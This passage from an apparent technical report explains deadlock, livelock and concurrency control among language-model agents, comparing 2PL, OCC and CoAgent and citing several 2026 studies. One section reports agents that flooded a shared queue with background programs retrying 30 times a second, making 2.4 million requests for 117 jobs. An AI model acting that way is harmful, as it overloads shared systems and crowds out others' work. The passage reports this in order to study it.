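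Random choices can also get around the theorem. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or published a protocol in which processes flip coins when they cannot agree. It reaches agreement with probability one if fewer than half of the processes can crash. A language model's random choice of words does not provide this guarantee by itself, because the protocol has to use the randomness at the right point.

The theorem also doesn't rule out deadlock detection, because deadlocked agents have not crashed and probes will find their cycle however long the messages take. However, the 1983 algorithms require the software of a crashed process to keep passing on probes, and Chandy and colleagues leave it to other methods to detect a failure that prevents this.

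### Choosing a victim

To break a deadlock over locks, the system chooses a *victim* from the cycle, undoes its work and releases its locks. Suppose three agents are deadlocked at 9:50:

| Agent | Started | Work since its last saved version | Actions that cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 4 minutes | None |
| B | 9:20 | 25 minutes | None |
| C | 9:40 | 10 minutes | Emailed a supplier |

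If the system stops the youngest agent, or the one that has worked for the least time overall, it will choose C. The supplier may then get a second email when C restarts. If the system minimises lost work, it will choose A, the oldest agent, because A has recently saved its work. Minimising lost work is probably the best rule for agents that save as they go, but the system then needs to know what each agent has saved and which of its actions are irreversible.

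The agents must also agree on the victim. If all three controllers send probes, all three agents may discover that they are deadlocked. If each then undoes its own work, two of them do so unnecessarily. In DDMon, a probe carries a list of the services it has passed through. With such a list, every controller could apply the same rule to the same agents and choose the same victim.

A deadlock victim is easier to interrupt than a younger agent stopped by wound-wait, because the victim is already waiting. If it is waiting for a tool call to return, the software can return an error that explains which of the victim's changes have been undone. The software should then give the file the victim released to the agent that was waiting for it before letting the victim try again. Otherwise the victim may take the file back and recreate the deadlock.

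Recovery code can contain mistakes. In another of Pinto's incidents, Claude Code wrote code to retry after a database deadlock. The first version wrongly undid the transaction between attempts, and the problem took three fixes.

Stopping the agent with the least work to lose can starve that agent, because after a restart it has almost nothing to lose and is likely to be stopped again. The system can prevent this by counting, say, ten extra minutes of work for an agent each time it stops that agent. After three stops, the agent's total is at least 30 minutes, more than B's 25. If the system stops the youngest agent instead, stopped agents have to keep their original start times, as they do under wait-die.

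Undoing work may not help when agents are waiting for each other's messages. If A needs the record format from B and B needs the price unit from A, a restarted A will probably ask the same question again. The software has to end one agent's wait and show it the other's question, or get the missing answer from a person.

### What an agent system has to record

Detection and recovery need a record of:

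- each request, with its own number and the times when it began and ended;
- who holds the resource or owes the reply;
- whether the waiting agent needs every reply or only some;
- which agents have finished or crashed; and
- what each agent has saved and which of its actions cannot be undone.

Locking software has most of the information about locks, but many waits between language-model agents exist only in the text they write. For example, if agent A writes, "I'll leave the price page until B has settled the format," and ends its turn, no request is open, so the monitor adds no arrow to its graph. If B is waiting for A in the same way, the graph is empty even though neither agent will continue.

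Current tracing tools may not record these waits. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that captures workflow phases, agents, tool calls and model calls. A log like this can show that A has spent ten minutes waiting for B to do a task, but it may not show what B is waiting for.

Recorded durations are a poor measure of delays between agents. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) delayed responses between agents by about 15 seconds and compared the recorded durations with those of runs without the delay. The durations with the delay ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer, because each also included the other agent's work, which varied.

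The monitor also has to know when agents finish, because others can get stuck waiting for a finished agent without forming a cycle. *TraceFix* describes a protocol, designed by a model, in which one agent finished before another had completed its revisions, and three more agents then got stuck behind them. A search for cycles would have missed this. The paper's software found the fault by exploring the protocol's possible states before any agents ran.

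One solution is to give agents an explicit command for waiting. O'Connor's SPELL does this for messages. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to characters in video games. One language model plans for the whole team and writes steps such as "wait until this teammate reaches that point". The software turns these steps into a wait-for graph and searches it for cycles on every frame of the game. If it finds a cycle, it asks the model for a new plan.

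The search in *SyncPlan* covers only waits for teammates. Characters can also wait for a condition in the game, but these waits are not in the graph. Suppose one cook is waiting for a pot to fill, and the cook who should fill it is waiting for the first cook. The graph has one arrow and no cycle, so the search would miss this deadlock. It can also miss waits by free-form agents, because an agent can ignore the command and just write that it will wait.

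Whoever is diagnosing the problem also needs access to the records. Five of Pinto's eight incidents depended on the timing of concurrent work, and Claude Code's first diagnosis was wrong in all five. In each case it lacked some access to the live system. Obstacles included a truncated deadlock report and having to wait for a person to run its database queries, by which time a lock might have disappeared. Pinto recommends a "flight recorder" that saves locks and deadlocks as they happen. His evidence comes from one team, whose agent he directed himself, and he could not test whether a stronger model would have needed less access.

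### Finding deadlocks in agents' text

No published study appears to measure how accurately software can build a wait-for graph from what language-model agents write, or whether the agents notice that they are deadlocked. Researchers could measure that accuracy by running agents that use an explicit waiting command, hiding the record of those commands, and asking a model to work out which agents were waiting for which others.

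Related methods use movement instead of text. *STCLocker* (2025) predicts the paths of driverless vehicles to infer which is waiting for which, then searches for cycles of waiting. In *LLMDR* (2025), a language model reads a log of positions on a grid and looks for agents that have stopped or are wandering. This can reveal that an agent is making no progress, but the agent may be waiting for a slow one rather than deadlocked.

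The closest evidence on diagnosing deadlock from agent logs comes from tests of other faults. Zhang and colleagues introduced ten kinds of fault, including timeouts, delays and repeated tool calls, into five multi-agent applications, then asked models to identify the fault from the log of a single run. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Models with up to 14 billion parameters scored 13.6–19.2%. Stronger models may do better, and a deadlock might be easier to recognise if the log records every wait.

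Detecting a fault may not be enough to fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using AI tools to label the faults. The systems detected the fault in about a third of the runs, but their response never removed the faulty state.

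## Locks and rollbacks when a task lasts minutes

When a database breaks a deadlock, it undoes one task's work and runs that task again, usually within milliseconds. For a language-model agent, the same rollback can throw away many minutes of work. This affects both main methods databases use to keep simultaneous tasks serializable.

In two-phase locking (2PL), here in its strict form, a task takes locks as it needs them and keeps them all until it ends. In optimistic concurrency control (OCC), tasks take no locks. Each task works on a private copy, and when it tries to save, software checks whether anything it read has since changed. If so, the software discards the task's work and restarts it.

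### Two agents that read the same file

Suppose A and B both read prices.py at 9:00 and have to change it. A's task takes eight minutes, and A is ready to write its change after six. B's takes ten, and B is ready to write after seven.

Under 2PL, both agents can hold a shared lock to read the file, but changing it requires an exclusive lock. At 9:06, A asks to upgrade its shared lock to an exclusive one and has to wait for B to release its shared lock. At 9:07, B asks for the same upgrade and has to wait for A. Neither will release its shared lock before it finishes, so they are deadlocked over a single file.

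Under OCC, no agent waits for a lock, so the agents can't deadlock over the file. A finishes at 9:08, and because nothing it read has changed, the software installs A's version. B finishes at 9:10, but prices.py has changed since B read it, so B has to start again.

| Method | What happens | Both finished |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | B starts when A finishes at 9:08. | 9:18 |
| No coordination | B overwrites A's change. | 9:10 |
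| 2PL | The system breaks the deadlock at 9:07 by stopping B. A finishes at 9:09, and B starts again. | 9:19 |
| OCC | B fails the check at 9:10 and starts again. | 9:20 |

Both methods protect A's change, but in this example they are slower than running the agents one after the other. They also use more tokens, because B does much of its work twice.

An agent that expects to change a file can avoid the deadlock by taking the exclusive lock before it reads. B would then wait from 9:00 to 9:08 and finish at 9:18. But agents often don't know which files they will change until they have read them.

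OCC has a different weakness. An agent that reads widely and works for a long time may fail the check again and again while quicker agents keep saving their changes. The group as a whole still makes progress, because B fails only when another task has succeeded.

How often this happens depends on what the software checks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares three conditions for rejecting a change: anything in the shared system has changed, anything the agent read has changed, or a specific fact the change relies on is no longer true. If another agent adds a comment to prices.py, B's work fails the first two checks but passes the third if B relied only on a function's name. The third check rejects the least work, but someone has to state the fact in a form software can test.

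The check also has to run at the right time. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, the optimistic version ran its check only when an agent changed something, so an agent could read an old file and report its out-of-date contents to another agent without triggering the check. The locking version rejected conflicting changes instead of making agents wait. In a test with an editor and a reviewer, both versions discarded the reviewer's change in every session, after the model had done the work.

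### Estimating the deadlock rate

*The Dangers of Replication and a Solution* (Gray, Helland and colleagues, 1996) derives a rough estimate of how often locks lead to deadlock. The paper is mainly about databases with copies at several sites, but it begins with the single-site case, which is the relevant one here.

Suppose ten agents are working at any one time in a project of 10,000 files. Each locks ten randomly chosen files, one after another, and holds the locks until it finishes.

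1. The agents are on average halfway through, so together they hold about 50 locks.
2. The chance that a request meets a locked file is therefore 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%.
3. Each agent makes ten requests, so the chance that it ever has to wait is about 5%.
4. If A waits for B, they deadlock only if B also waits for A. B has a 5% chance of waiting for someone, and about one in ten of its waits would be for A. The chance of deadlock is therefore 5% × 5% ÷ 10, or 1 in 4,000 for each task.

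With n agents, k locks per agent and D files, the chance of waiting is about nk²/(2D) and the chance of deadlock is about nk⁴/(4D²). The deadlock estimate covers only cycles of two agents, because longer cycles are even rarer when waits are rare.

The number of locks matters most. If each agent locks 20 files instead of ten, the chance of deadlock rises 16-fold, to 1 in 250. In practice it may rise further, because agents with more to do take longer and more of them overlap. Gray and colleagues assume that new tasks start at a constant rate of r per second and that each step takes T seconds, so n = rkT. The number of deadlocks per second is then about

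r² × T × k⁵ / (4D²).

By this formula, tasks that take ten times as many locks cause 100,000 times as many deadlocks.

Slower steps have a much weaker effect. If steps take twice as long and tasks keep arriving at the same rate, twice as many agents work at once and the number of deadlocks doubles. If the number of agents stays at ten, however, the estimated risk for each task doesn't depend on T. It remains 1 in 4,000, although each deadlock wastes twice as much time.

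The effect of broad reading is harder to estimate, because Gray and colleagues ignore reads. Reading is less dangerous than writing, because shared locks block only agents that want to make changes. If each agent reads m files and changes w others, the same reasoning, with collisions between two reads left out, gives a chance of waiting of about nw(2m + w)/(2D). Suppose each agent in the ten-agent project changes two files. If each reads 60 files instead of 20, its chance of waiting rises from about 4% to 12%. Its chance of deadlock grows roughly with the square of the amount agents read, so it rises about eightfold.

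The estimate works only when waits are rare. If each of the ten agents takes exclusive locks on 50 files, the formula puts the chance of waiting at 125%, which is impossible. Several of its other assumptions also fit coding agents poorly:

- It has every file equally likely to be in use, but agents on one project tend to need the same central files. If all the work falls in a tenth of the files, the estimate rises a hundredfold.
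- It spreads lock requests evenly over each task. Agents usually read a lot at the start, so they hold most of their shared locks for nearly the whole task.
- It ignores the extra time that agents hold locks while they are themselves waiting, which can be minutes.
- It assumes that agents take locks in random order. Agents that follow a fixed order never deadlock, whatever the formula gives.

The first three make deadlock more likely than the formula suggests, so the formula is better for comparing designs than for predicting how likely deadlock is. Yang and colleagues, for example, list locking single functions as an alternative to locking whole files. If each agent still needs about as many locks as before, dividing the project into ten times as many items cuts the estimate by a factor of 100.

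Gray and colleagues also warn that a prototype can work well and then fail when it is scaled up. Under the single-site formula, ten times as many agents doing the same kind of work cause a hundred times as many deadlocks. A successful trial with two or three agents is therefore weak evidence that a hundred will rarely deadlock.

### Telling agents what has changed

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent on the idea that a language model, unlike an ordinary database program, can judge whether a change matters to its plan and repair only the part that depends on it. Their software therefore informs agents of conflicts instead of blocking or restarting them. It works as follows:

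1. **Order.** Before the agents start, the software puts them in order, say A first and B second. They run at the same time, but the result has to match what they would have produced if A had finished before B began.
2. **Declared tools.** Agents act only through tools that declare which items each call reads and changes.
3. **Filtered reads.** An agent sees changes by agents before it in the order, but none by agents after it. If B has already changed orders.py, A still gets the version without B's change.
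4. **Immediate writes.** Changes take effect at once, and the software corrects any that arrive out of order. Suppose both agents add a line to a log and B's line goes in first. The software removes B's line, adds A's and puts B's back. If both set the same price unit and B does so first, the software records A's value but leaves B's in place, because B's would have been the final one anyway.
5. **One-way notices.** If A changes something that B has already read, B receives the new value before its next model call. B then decides whether its plan depends on the old value, and redoes only the steps that do.
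6. **Finishing.** An agent's work becomes final only when it has dealt with all its notices.

For filtered reads, the software keeps old versions of anything easy to copy, such as files. It can't copy a list of running programs, so it records the list after every change. If neither approach works, as with an arbitrary database query, it temporarily undoes B's changes, runs A's query and tells B, which decides whether to make the changes again.

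Like wait-die and wound-wait, the method prevents cycles by ordering the agents. Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. If all agents notified one another, they could keep overturning each other's work forever. Unlike in wound-wait, a later agent normally keeps most of its work when an earlier one conflicts with it.

### Five methods on ten pairs of tasks

Lyu and colleagues compared this method with four others. They took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, in which agents repair faults in a live computer cluster. The original tasks never compete for the same item, so for each one they wrote a second task that conflicts with it. They ran each of the ten pairs ten times under each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash. A run counted as correct if it was serializable.

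In the 2PL version, a detector found deadlocks and chose an agent as the victim. The software undid the victim's changes and cleared its context before it restarted. A run counted as a failure if an agent had to restart five times.

| Method | Speed compared with one after the other | Tokens compared with one after the other | Conflicts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | Not handled |
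| 2PL | 1.04 times | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks |
| OCC | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | Handled by notices and reordering |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs were correct. 2PL and OCC were correct far more often, but lost nearly all the time saved by running the agents together. CoAgent kept most of that saving, and its correctness was about 5% below that of running the tasks one after the other. In five of the 100 runs, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

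The deadlocks under 2PL mostly followed the pattern in the prices.py example. Agents read widely at the start and took many shared locks, then blocked each other when they tried to make changes.

These rates measure how each method performs once a conflict occurs, not how often agents deadlock in ordinary work, because the researchers designed every pair to conflict. The tests also used only two agents and one small model. A larger group would produce more notices to judge, though a stronger model might judge them better.

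The comparison may also overstate CoAgent's advantage. Its agents learned which item had changed and its new value, while an agent aborted under 2PL restarted with an empty context. An agent that kept its notes and received a list of the changes might recover much faster under 2PL or OCC. Yang and colleagues identify giving such detailed feedback, rather than a bare instruction to retry, as a separate design choice. A test that gave every method the same feedback would show how much of the benefit comes from CoAgent's ordering.

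### The canary under each method

One of the ten pairs was the canary case from the first section, in which A repairs services running a bad image while B builds a trial copy of one of them. Lyu and colleagues give these timings:

| Method | Time in seconds | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 | Good |
| No coordination | 31.8 | Bad |
| 2PL | 53.1 | Good |
| OCC | 63.7 | Good |
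| CoAgent | 32.8 | Good |

Under 2PL, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The detector stopped B, which released its locks, and A carried out its repairs. B restarted, but its first read needed something A had locked, so it waited again until A finished. B was idle for about 21 seconds in all and then repeated its whole task.

Under OCC, both agents worked without interruption. B had started by reading the state of the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs changed something B had read. A finished first, and B then failed its check and lost about 32 seconds of work. The failure didn't identify which part of B's work was out of date, so B redid all of it.

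Under CoAgent, A repaired the service at 15.7 seconds and B received a notice with the new image. B checked the service again, saw that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The run used 1.2 times as many tokens as running the tasks one after the other.

The canary was easy to repair because only one setting depended on the old value. If B had spent twenty minutes designing code around a fact that then changed, repairing the work might have taken nearly as long as starting over.

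### What the proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that CoAgent's results are serializable. They imagine a run in which every read and write happens at its agent's place in the chosen order. The software's reordering makes the final state the same as in that run, and the agents' repairs make them behave as if they had read the right values. In the imagined run, every dependency leads from an earlier agent to a later one, so there is no cycle and the result matches the chosen order.

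The proof depends on three assumptions about the agents:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone, and the tasks make sense in any order.
- Agents use only the declared tools, the declarations are accurate, and agents read each notice before acting again.
- An agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether it matters, and repairs exactly the work that depended on the old value.

Software can enforce much of the second assumption, but accurate declarations are hard to write. A single command to a cluster may set off further changes that the command doesn't specify. Lyu and colleagues also cite S-Bus, a system that tried to use agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they had read, but missed 74% of the reads in one coding test.

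The third assumption failed in the five runs with misjudged notices. With 2PL or OCC, the software imposes the remedy, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a model's judgement. With CoAgent, a misjudgement can leave a wrong result that nobody notices, as with the original canary. Whether the time saved is worth that risk will probably differ between a draft report and a payments system.

The proof covers only the state after all the agents have finished and no notices remain, so it guarantees only safety. The order also helps with liveness. No notice ever reaches the first agent, so it finishes as it would have alone. After that, nothing can disturb the second agent, and so on through the order. But this works only if each agent eventually finishes.

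### Actions that cannot be undone

Rollback is often harder for agents than for databases, because agents' changes take effect in the outside world. OCC needs somewhere to keep unfinished changes, but an agent repairing a running cluster has no private copy to test the repair on. When 2PL breaks a deadlock, it has to undo the victim's changes, and most tools have no undo command.

Each CoAgent tool therefore has three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal would need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a copy of its structure and contents. The 2PL version in the experiment used the same undo scripts, an advantage that many current agent systems would lack.

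Restoring a setting doesn't undo everything that happened while the change was in effect. If B's change sent customers to a faulty service for ten seconds, the undo script can correct the routing but not the failed orders.

In CoAgent, an agent must wait for every agent before it in the order to finish before it takes an irreversible step, such as emailing an outsider or making a payment. These waits can't form a cycle, because agents wait only for earlier ones. They can still last forever if an earlier agent hangs, so the system also needs a deadline or a person who can remove the stuck agent.

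Tools of this kind take work to build, and many agents use a general command line instead, where software can't easily tell what a command will read or change. CoAgent has a separate agent make the tools, and this agent may inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 AIOpsLab tasks, that agent built 25 tools, and all 12 that made changes had a working undo script. Agents running the larger DeepSeek v4 pro completed 63 tasks with these tools, compared with 45 with an ordinary command line, and took 20% less time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the tools suggesting where to look for faults, so the gain isn't evidence about handling conflicts.

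### Keeping agents out of each other's way

Developers who run large groups of coding agents have mostly turned to dividing the work. At Cursor, Lin first tried locks, but agents held them too long or failed to release them. Lin then tried optimistic concurrency control (OCC), which let agents read freely but rejected a write if the state had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust than locks, but with no hierarchy, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

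Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting didn't teach the agents to use locks properly. They also rarely used a tool for waiting on another agent's work. A hierarchy worked better. Planners divided the project into tasks, and each worker did one task on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers.

To combine the copies, Lin's team first sent all changes through an "integrator" agent, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so the team removed it. Requiring perfect code before every save also failed, because one small error could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. To avoid waiting, the final system tolerated a small, steady rate of errors during the work, and it reached about 1,000 saved changes (*commits*) an hour. Lin suggests having an agent regularly clean up a separate copy for release.

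According to Lin, ordinary development tools such as Git (version control) and Cargo (builds) use shared locks that suit a single developer better than hundreds of agents. Cursor later built its own version-control system, which reached about 1,000 commits a second.

In Carlini's compiler project, the lock files covered tasks rather than code, so two agents with different tasks could still edit the same file. Their changes often conflicted when merged, but the agents usually resolved the conflicts themselves. The locks stopped helping when the agents tried to compile Linux, because that was one huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

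Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the agents' own compiler and most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler. If the result failed, the fault involved the selected files. Different agents could then work on different bugs. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so the agents needed further tests to find those pairs.

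Agents may also divide files without being told to. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on swarms of 10 to 80 agents that each spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. The researchers measured how many *pull requests* (proposals to add changes to the main version) the agents merged, and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
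|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents worked in the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarms opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarms opened 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. In the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms, agents avoided most conflicts by rarely touching one another's files, so a high merge rate is poor evidence that agents can work together on shared code. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged often while also working on one another's files. None of the models produced a good game. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

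Dividing files reduces waiting, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result. In the canary case, A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, but a fault still arose because B relied on something that A was changing. Separate copies have a similar weakness. Lyu and colleagues point out that Git detects when two agents have edited the same lines, but not when one agent's new code calls a function that another has renamed.

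Some projects are much easier to divide. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch of the code. When 100 agents shared one machine instead, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

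The 1,000 agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. A claim can last for hours, but the database needs a lock only while it records the claim, and databases handle such short locks well. Other agents can then see that the task is taken and choose another.

Formal proofs also suit this division unusually well, because once agents have agreed on a statement, others can use it without depending on how it is proved. An agent can then rewrite the proof without breaking anyone else's. In the web shop, B's code can break when A renames a function that B is using.

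## Livelock, or activity without progress

Agents that never wait for one another can't deadlock, but they can keep undoing or repeating one another's work. Suppose agent A changes prices.py to suit orders.py, agent B changes orders.py to suit the new prices.py, and A has to start again. If this never stops, the agents are livelocked.

What counts as progress depends on the task. Two agents that check a server every minute forever are doing their job if their task is to monitor it, but not if their task is to repair it.

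In some livelocks, agents repeat the same actions, like the two coding agents that kept taking and releasing the same files. The thesis *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) calls this kind of recurring pattern an oscillation. It adds that livelocked agents may instead keep making evasive moves without ever returning to an earlier state.

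### When every agent gets its turn

Suppose agent A can't continue until agent B saves a file, so A keeps checking for it. B is ready to save, but the scheduler gives every turn to A. A could keep checking forever, although one turn for B would end the loop. The fault is in the scheduling, and B's lack of turns is called starvation.

To exclude such cases, a definition of livelock can assume *fair scheduling*, which means that every agent that stays ready to act eventually gets a turn. A's endless checking is then not livelock, because B will get a turn and save the file. Two agents that release and retake their files in step are livelocked, because they both keep getting turns but never finish.

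*CIR+CVN* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that checks a model of a concurrent program before anyone relies on the program. The tool explores every state the model can reach and looks for a set of states the model could cycle through forever without finishing. It reports a deadlock as a definite bug but such a loop only as a warning, because it doesn't model how a scheduler chooses what runs next.

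Zhang and Liu say that such a loop would be a livelock under a fair scheduler. That seems too strong, because A's endless checking is such a loop and a fair scheduler would end it. Their converse result is more useful. If the model's states contain no such loop, the model can't livelock under any schedule.

### What a log can prove

A finite log usually can't prove that a livelock will last forever, but it can if the system is deterministic and the log records its complete state. Suppose the state after step 40 is the same as the state after step 10. Because the same state always leads to the same next step, the system will repeat steps 11 to 40 forever. If none of those steps completes the task, it will never be completed.

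The complete state must include everything that can affect what happens next, such as shared files, each agent's memory, messages in transit, running timers and whose turn it is. *Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (Farahat, 2026) defines livelock by repeated states in rings of simple programs, each of which can read only its own value and one neighbour's. A ring is livelocked if its values keep returning to the same combination without ever reaching an acceptable one. If the programs can choose between several next steps, a repeated state shows only that the livelock could last forever, because a different choice might lead out of it.

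Language-model agents rarely meet the conditions for such a proof, because their output is partly random and their contexts keep growing. An agent that has failed five times is not in the same state as it was after four failures. A loop in the agents' log is therefore evidence of livelock, but not proof that it will continue. The record of failures in an agent's context may even lead it to try something else and escape the loop.

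*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) counts an episode as a livelock when an agent's repeated tool calls meet a set criterion. By that measure, GPT-4o livelocked in every "dilemma" episode, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This is weak evidence about livelock between agents, because the tests covered single agents, older models and very few episodes. Repeated calls can also be useful, such as when an agent checks whether a long test has finished.

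Livelock can also be hard to rule out in advance. For a fixed number of simple programs, software can in principle search every state. But Farahat cites a proof by Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir that no algorithm can decide, for every possible set of rules, whether a ring of some size could livelock. A search through larger and larger rings will eventually find a livelock if one exists, but otherwise it may never end. Farahat's method can prove some sets of rules free of livelock for rings of every size and find livelocks under others, but it can also end without an answer.

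### Two agents that keep halving

Lyu and colleagues give a small example of a livelock between agents that repair their work after each conflict. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Both numbers start at 16.

Running the agents one after the other causes no trouble. If A goes first, it sets x to 8, and B then sets y to 4. If B goes first, y ends at 8 and x at 4.

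Now suppose the two agents run at the same time, and the software notifies each one whenever the other changes a number it has read. Each agent then redoes its task with the new number.

| Round | A's reading of y | A's new x | B's reading of x | B's new y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The agents can stop only if x is half of y and y is half of x. This would make x a quarter of itself, so x would have to be zero, but halving a positive number never gives zero. On a real computer, rounding would eventually end the run. If the agents rounded down to whole numbers, for example, both values would reach zero in the fifth round. But that result would be wrong, because running the agents one after the other, in either order, never gives two zeros.

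Changing the timing doesn't help either. If the agents take turns, A sets x to 8, B sets y to 4, A sets x to 2, B sets y to 1, and so on. A delay of a few seconds could free the two agents that release their files at the same time, but these agents are stuck because each one's change makes the other start again.

CoAgent's fixed order of agents prevents this. Suppose A comes first:

1. A sets x to 8 while B, which has read the old x, sets y to 8.
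2. The software tells B that x is now 8, and B changes y to 4.
3. The software doesn't tell A about B's changes, because B comes later in the order. Both agents are finished.

The result is x = 8 and y = 4, as if A had run first and B second.

Agents that keep adjusting to each other are not always livelocked. Suppose A sets a shop's advertising budget to 10% of forecast sales, and B forecasts sales of €50,000 plus €2 for every euro of advertising. If A starts with €5,000, B forecasts €60,000, A raises the budget to €6,000, and B forecasts €62,000. The changes shrink each time, and the figures settle at a budget of €6,250 and a forecast of €62,500. If the agents instead acted once each in a fixed order, they would stop at €5,000 and €60,000, before the budget matched the forecast. A fixed order therefore suits tasks that the agents could do one after the other, but not tasks that require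 them to keep adjusting until their results agree.

### Agents that keep giving way

Suppose agents A and B both see that nobody has started on the checkout page. Each adds its name to the task, sees the other's name and withdraws. The task is free again, so both add their names again.

The livelock ends if one agent is late enough, and the delay needed depends on the time between reading the list and claiming a task. An ordinary program might do both within a millisecond, so even a tiny delay separates two programs. If a model takes 30 seconds to choose a task after reading the list, two agents that read it up to 30 seconds apart may both find the same task free, so small differences in speed are not enough to separate them.

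Software can close the gap between checking a task and claiming it by doing both in a single step, so that only the first agent gets the task. A rule for ties also works. For example, if the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet always stays, only the other one gives way.

### Reviews that go in circles

In a common arrangement, one agent writes a draft and another accepts it or sends it back with comments. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that the two may go back and forth without converging if the writer can't satisfy the reviewer's comments.

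Suppose A writes the web shop's error messages and B reviews them. B asks for more detail, so that customers can see what went wrong. A adds it, and B objects that the messages now reveal too much about the shop's systems. A removes the detail, and B asks for it again. If B reviews each draft without seeing its earlier comments, it may not notice that it is contradicting itself. Showing B those comments could help the agents find wording that meets both demands.

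Sometimes no draft can meet every requirement. If a product description may have at most 50 words but must include a 60-word safety notice, agent A will fail however often it tries. Only a change in the requirements can end this loop, so the agents need a way to report that the requirements conflict.

Agents can also get into a loop without a formal review. Anthropic describes agents that share a store of notes, where one agent writes a finding, another adds a follow-up, and the first responds to that. They keep using tokens without getting closer to an answer.

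Negotiations can stall in a similar way. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes a sales agent whose counterpart won't continue until the agent clicks a link or signs a confidentiality agreement, which the agent's rules forbid. The agent politely declines, and the exchange stops advancing while the context keeps growing. The paper calls this a "compliance deadlock", but it is closer to livelock because both sides can still send messages. Its proposed remedy starts with software that detects the stall using fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

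### Retries that collide

Suppose agents A and B call a web service at the same moment, and it rejects both calls because it can handle only one at a time. If both try again after exactly one second, they will collide again. A common solution is *exponential backoff*, in which each agent waits for a random time and the range of possible waits doubles after every collision.

After the first collision, each agent picks one of two time slots at random. If they pick the same one, they choose again from four slots, and then from eight. The chance that they collide all three times is

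1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64.

If they chose from only two slots each time, the chance would be 1/8.

The range starts small because the agents don't know how many others are competing. Two agents would usually wait longer than necessary if they began with 16 slots. But if ten agents choose between two slots, there is only a 2% chance that any of them will have a slot to itself. With 16 slots, five or six of the ten will on average. Doubling the range therefore keeps waits short when few agents compete and spreads the agents out when there are many.

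Random delay is more useful for short requests than for long tasks, because each slot has to be long enough for one attempt to finish before the next begins. A call to a web service may need less than a second, but under optimistic concurrency control an attempt may be a whole ten-minute task. Eight slots would then take 80 minutes, while running two such agents one after the other would take 20.

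As with other random choices, ordinary software should pick the delays, because copies of a model often choose alike.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In one of its 2026 experiments, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that tried 30 times a second to get their jobs accepted. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

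This congestion was close to livelock, but not a pure case of it, because 117 jobs got through. Anthropic doesn't give the system's capacity, so it is also unclear how many jobs the requests kept out. If the system had room for only about 120 jobs, the agents wasted requests but lost little work. If it had room for thousands, handling the rejected requests may have used up bandwidth that the jobs needed. In that case, even more requests could have brought the system close to a complete stop.

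Backoff would reduce the flood of requests only if all the agents used it. When the others ask 30 times a second, an agent that asks once a minute will rarely get a job accepted. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the model collaborates. The queue software could instead keep one request per job and show each agent its place in the queue, so repeating a request would gain nothing.

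### Conversations that don't end

Early language-model agents sometimes couldn't finish a conversation. In a 2023 experiment, two GPT-3.5 Turbo agents worked together, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye over and over without advancing the task. Sometimes the agents recognised that they were in a loop but couldn't get out of it. The researchers gave the instructing agent a code word for ending the conversation and set a 40-message limit.

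Later models often finish when they have a clear task and a way to stop. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer's agent and a seller's agent. Each agent had a tool for ending the conversation, and about 93% of conversations ended successfully, for example with a booking or a sale. The experiment limited the number of turns, so we can't tell from it how long the other conversations would have lasted.

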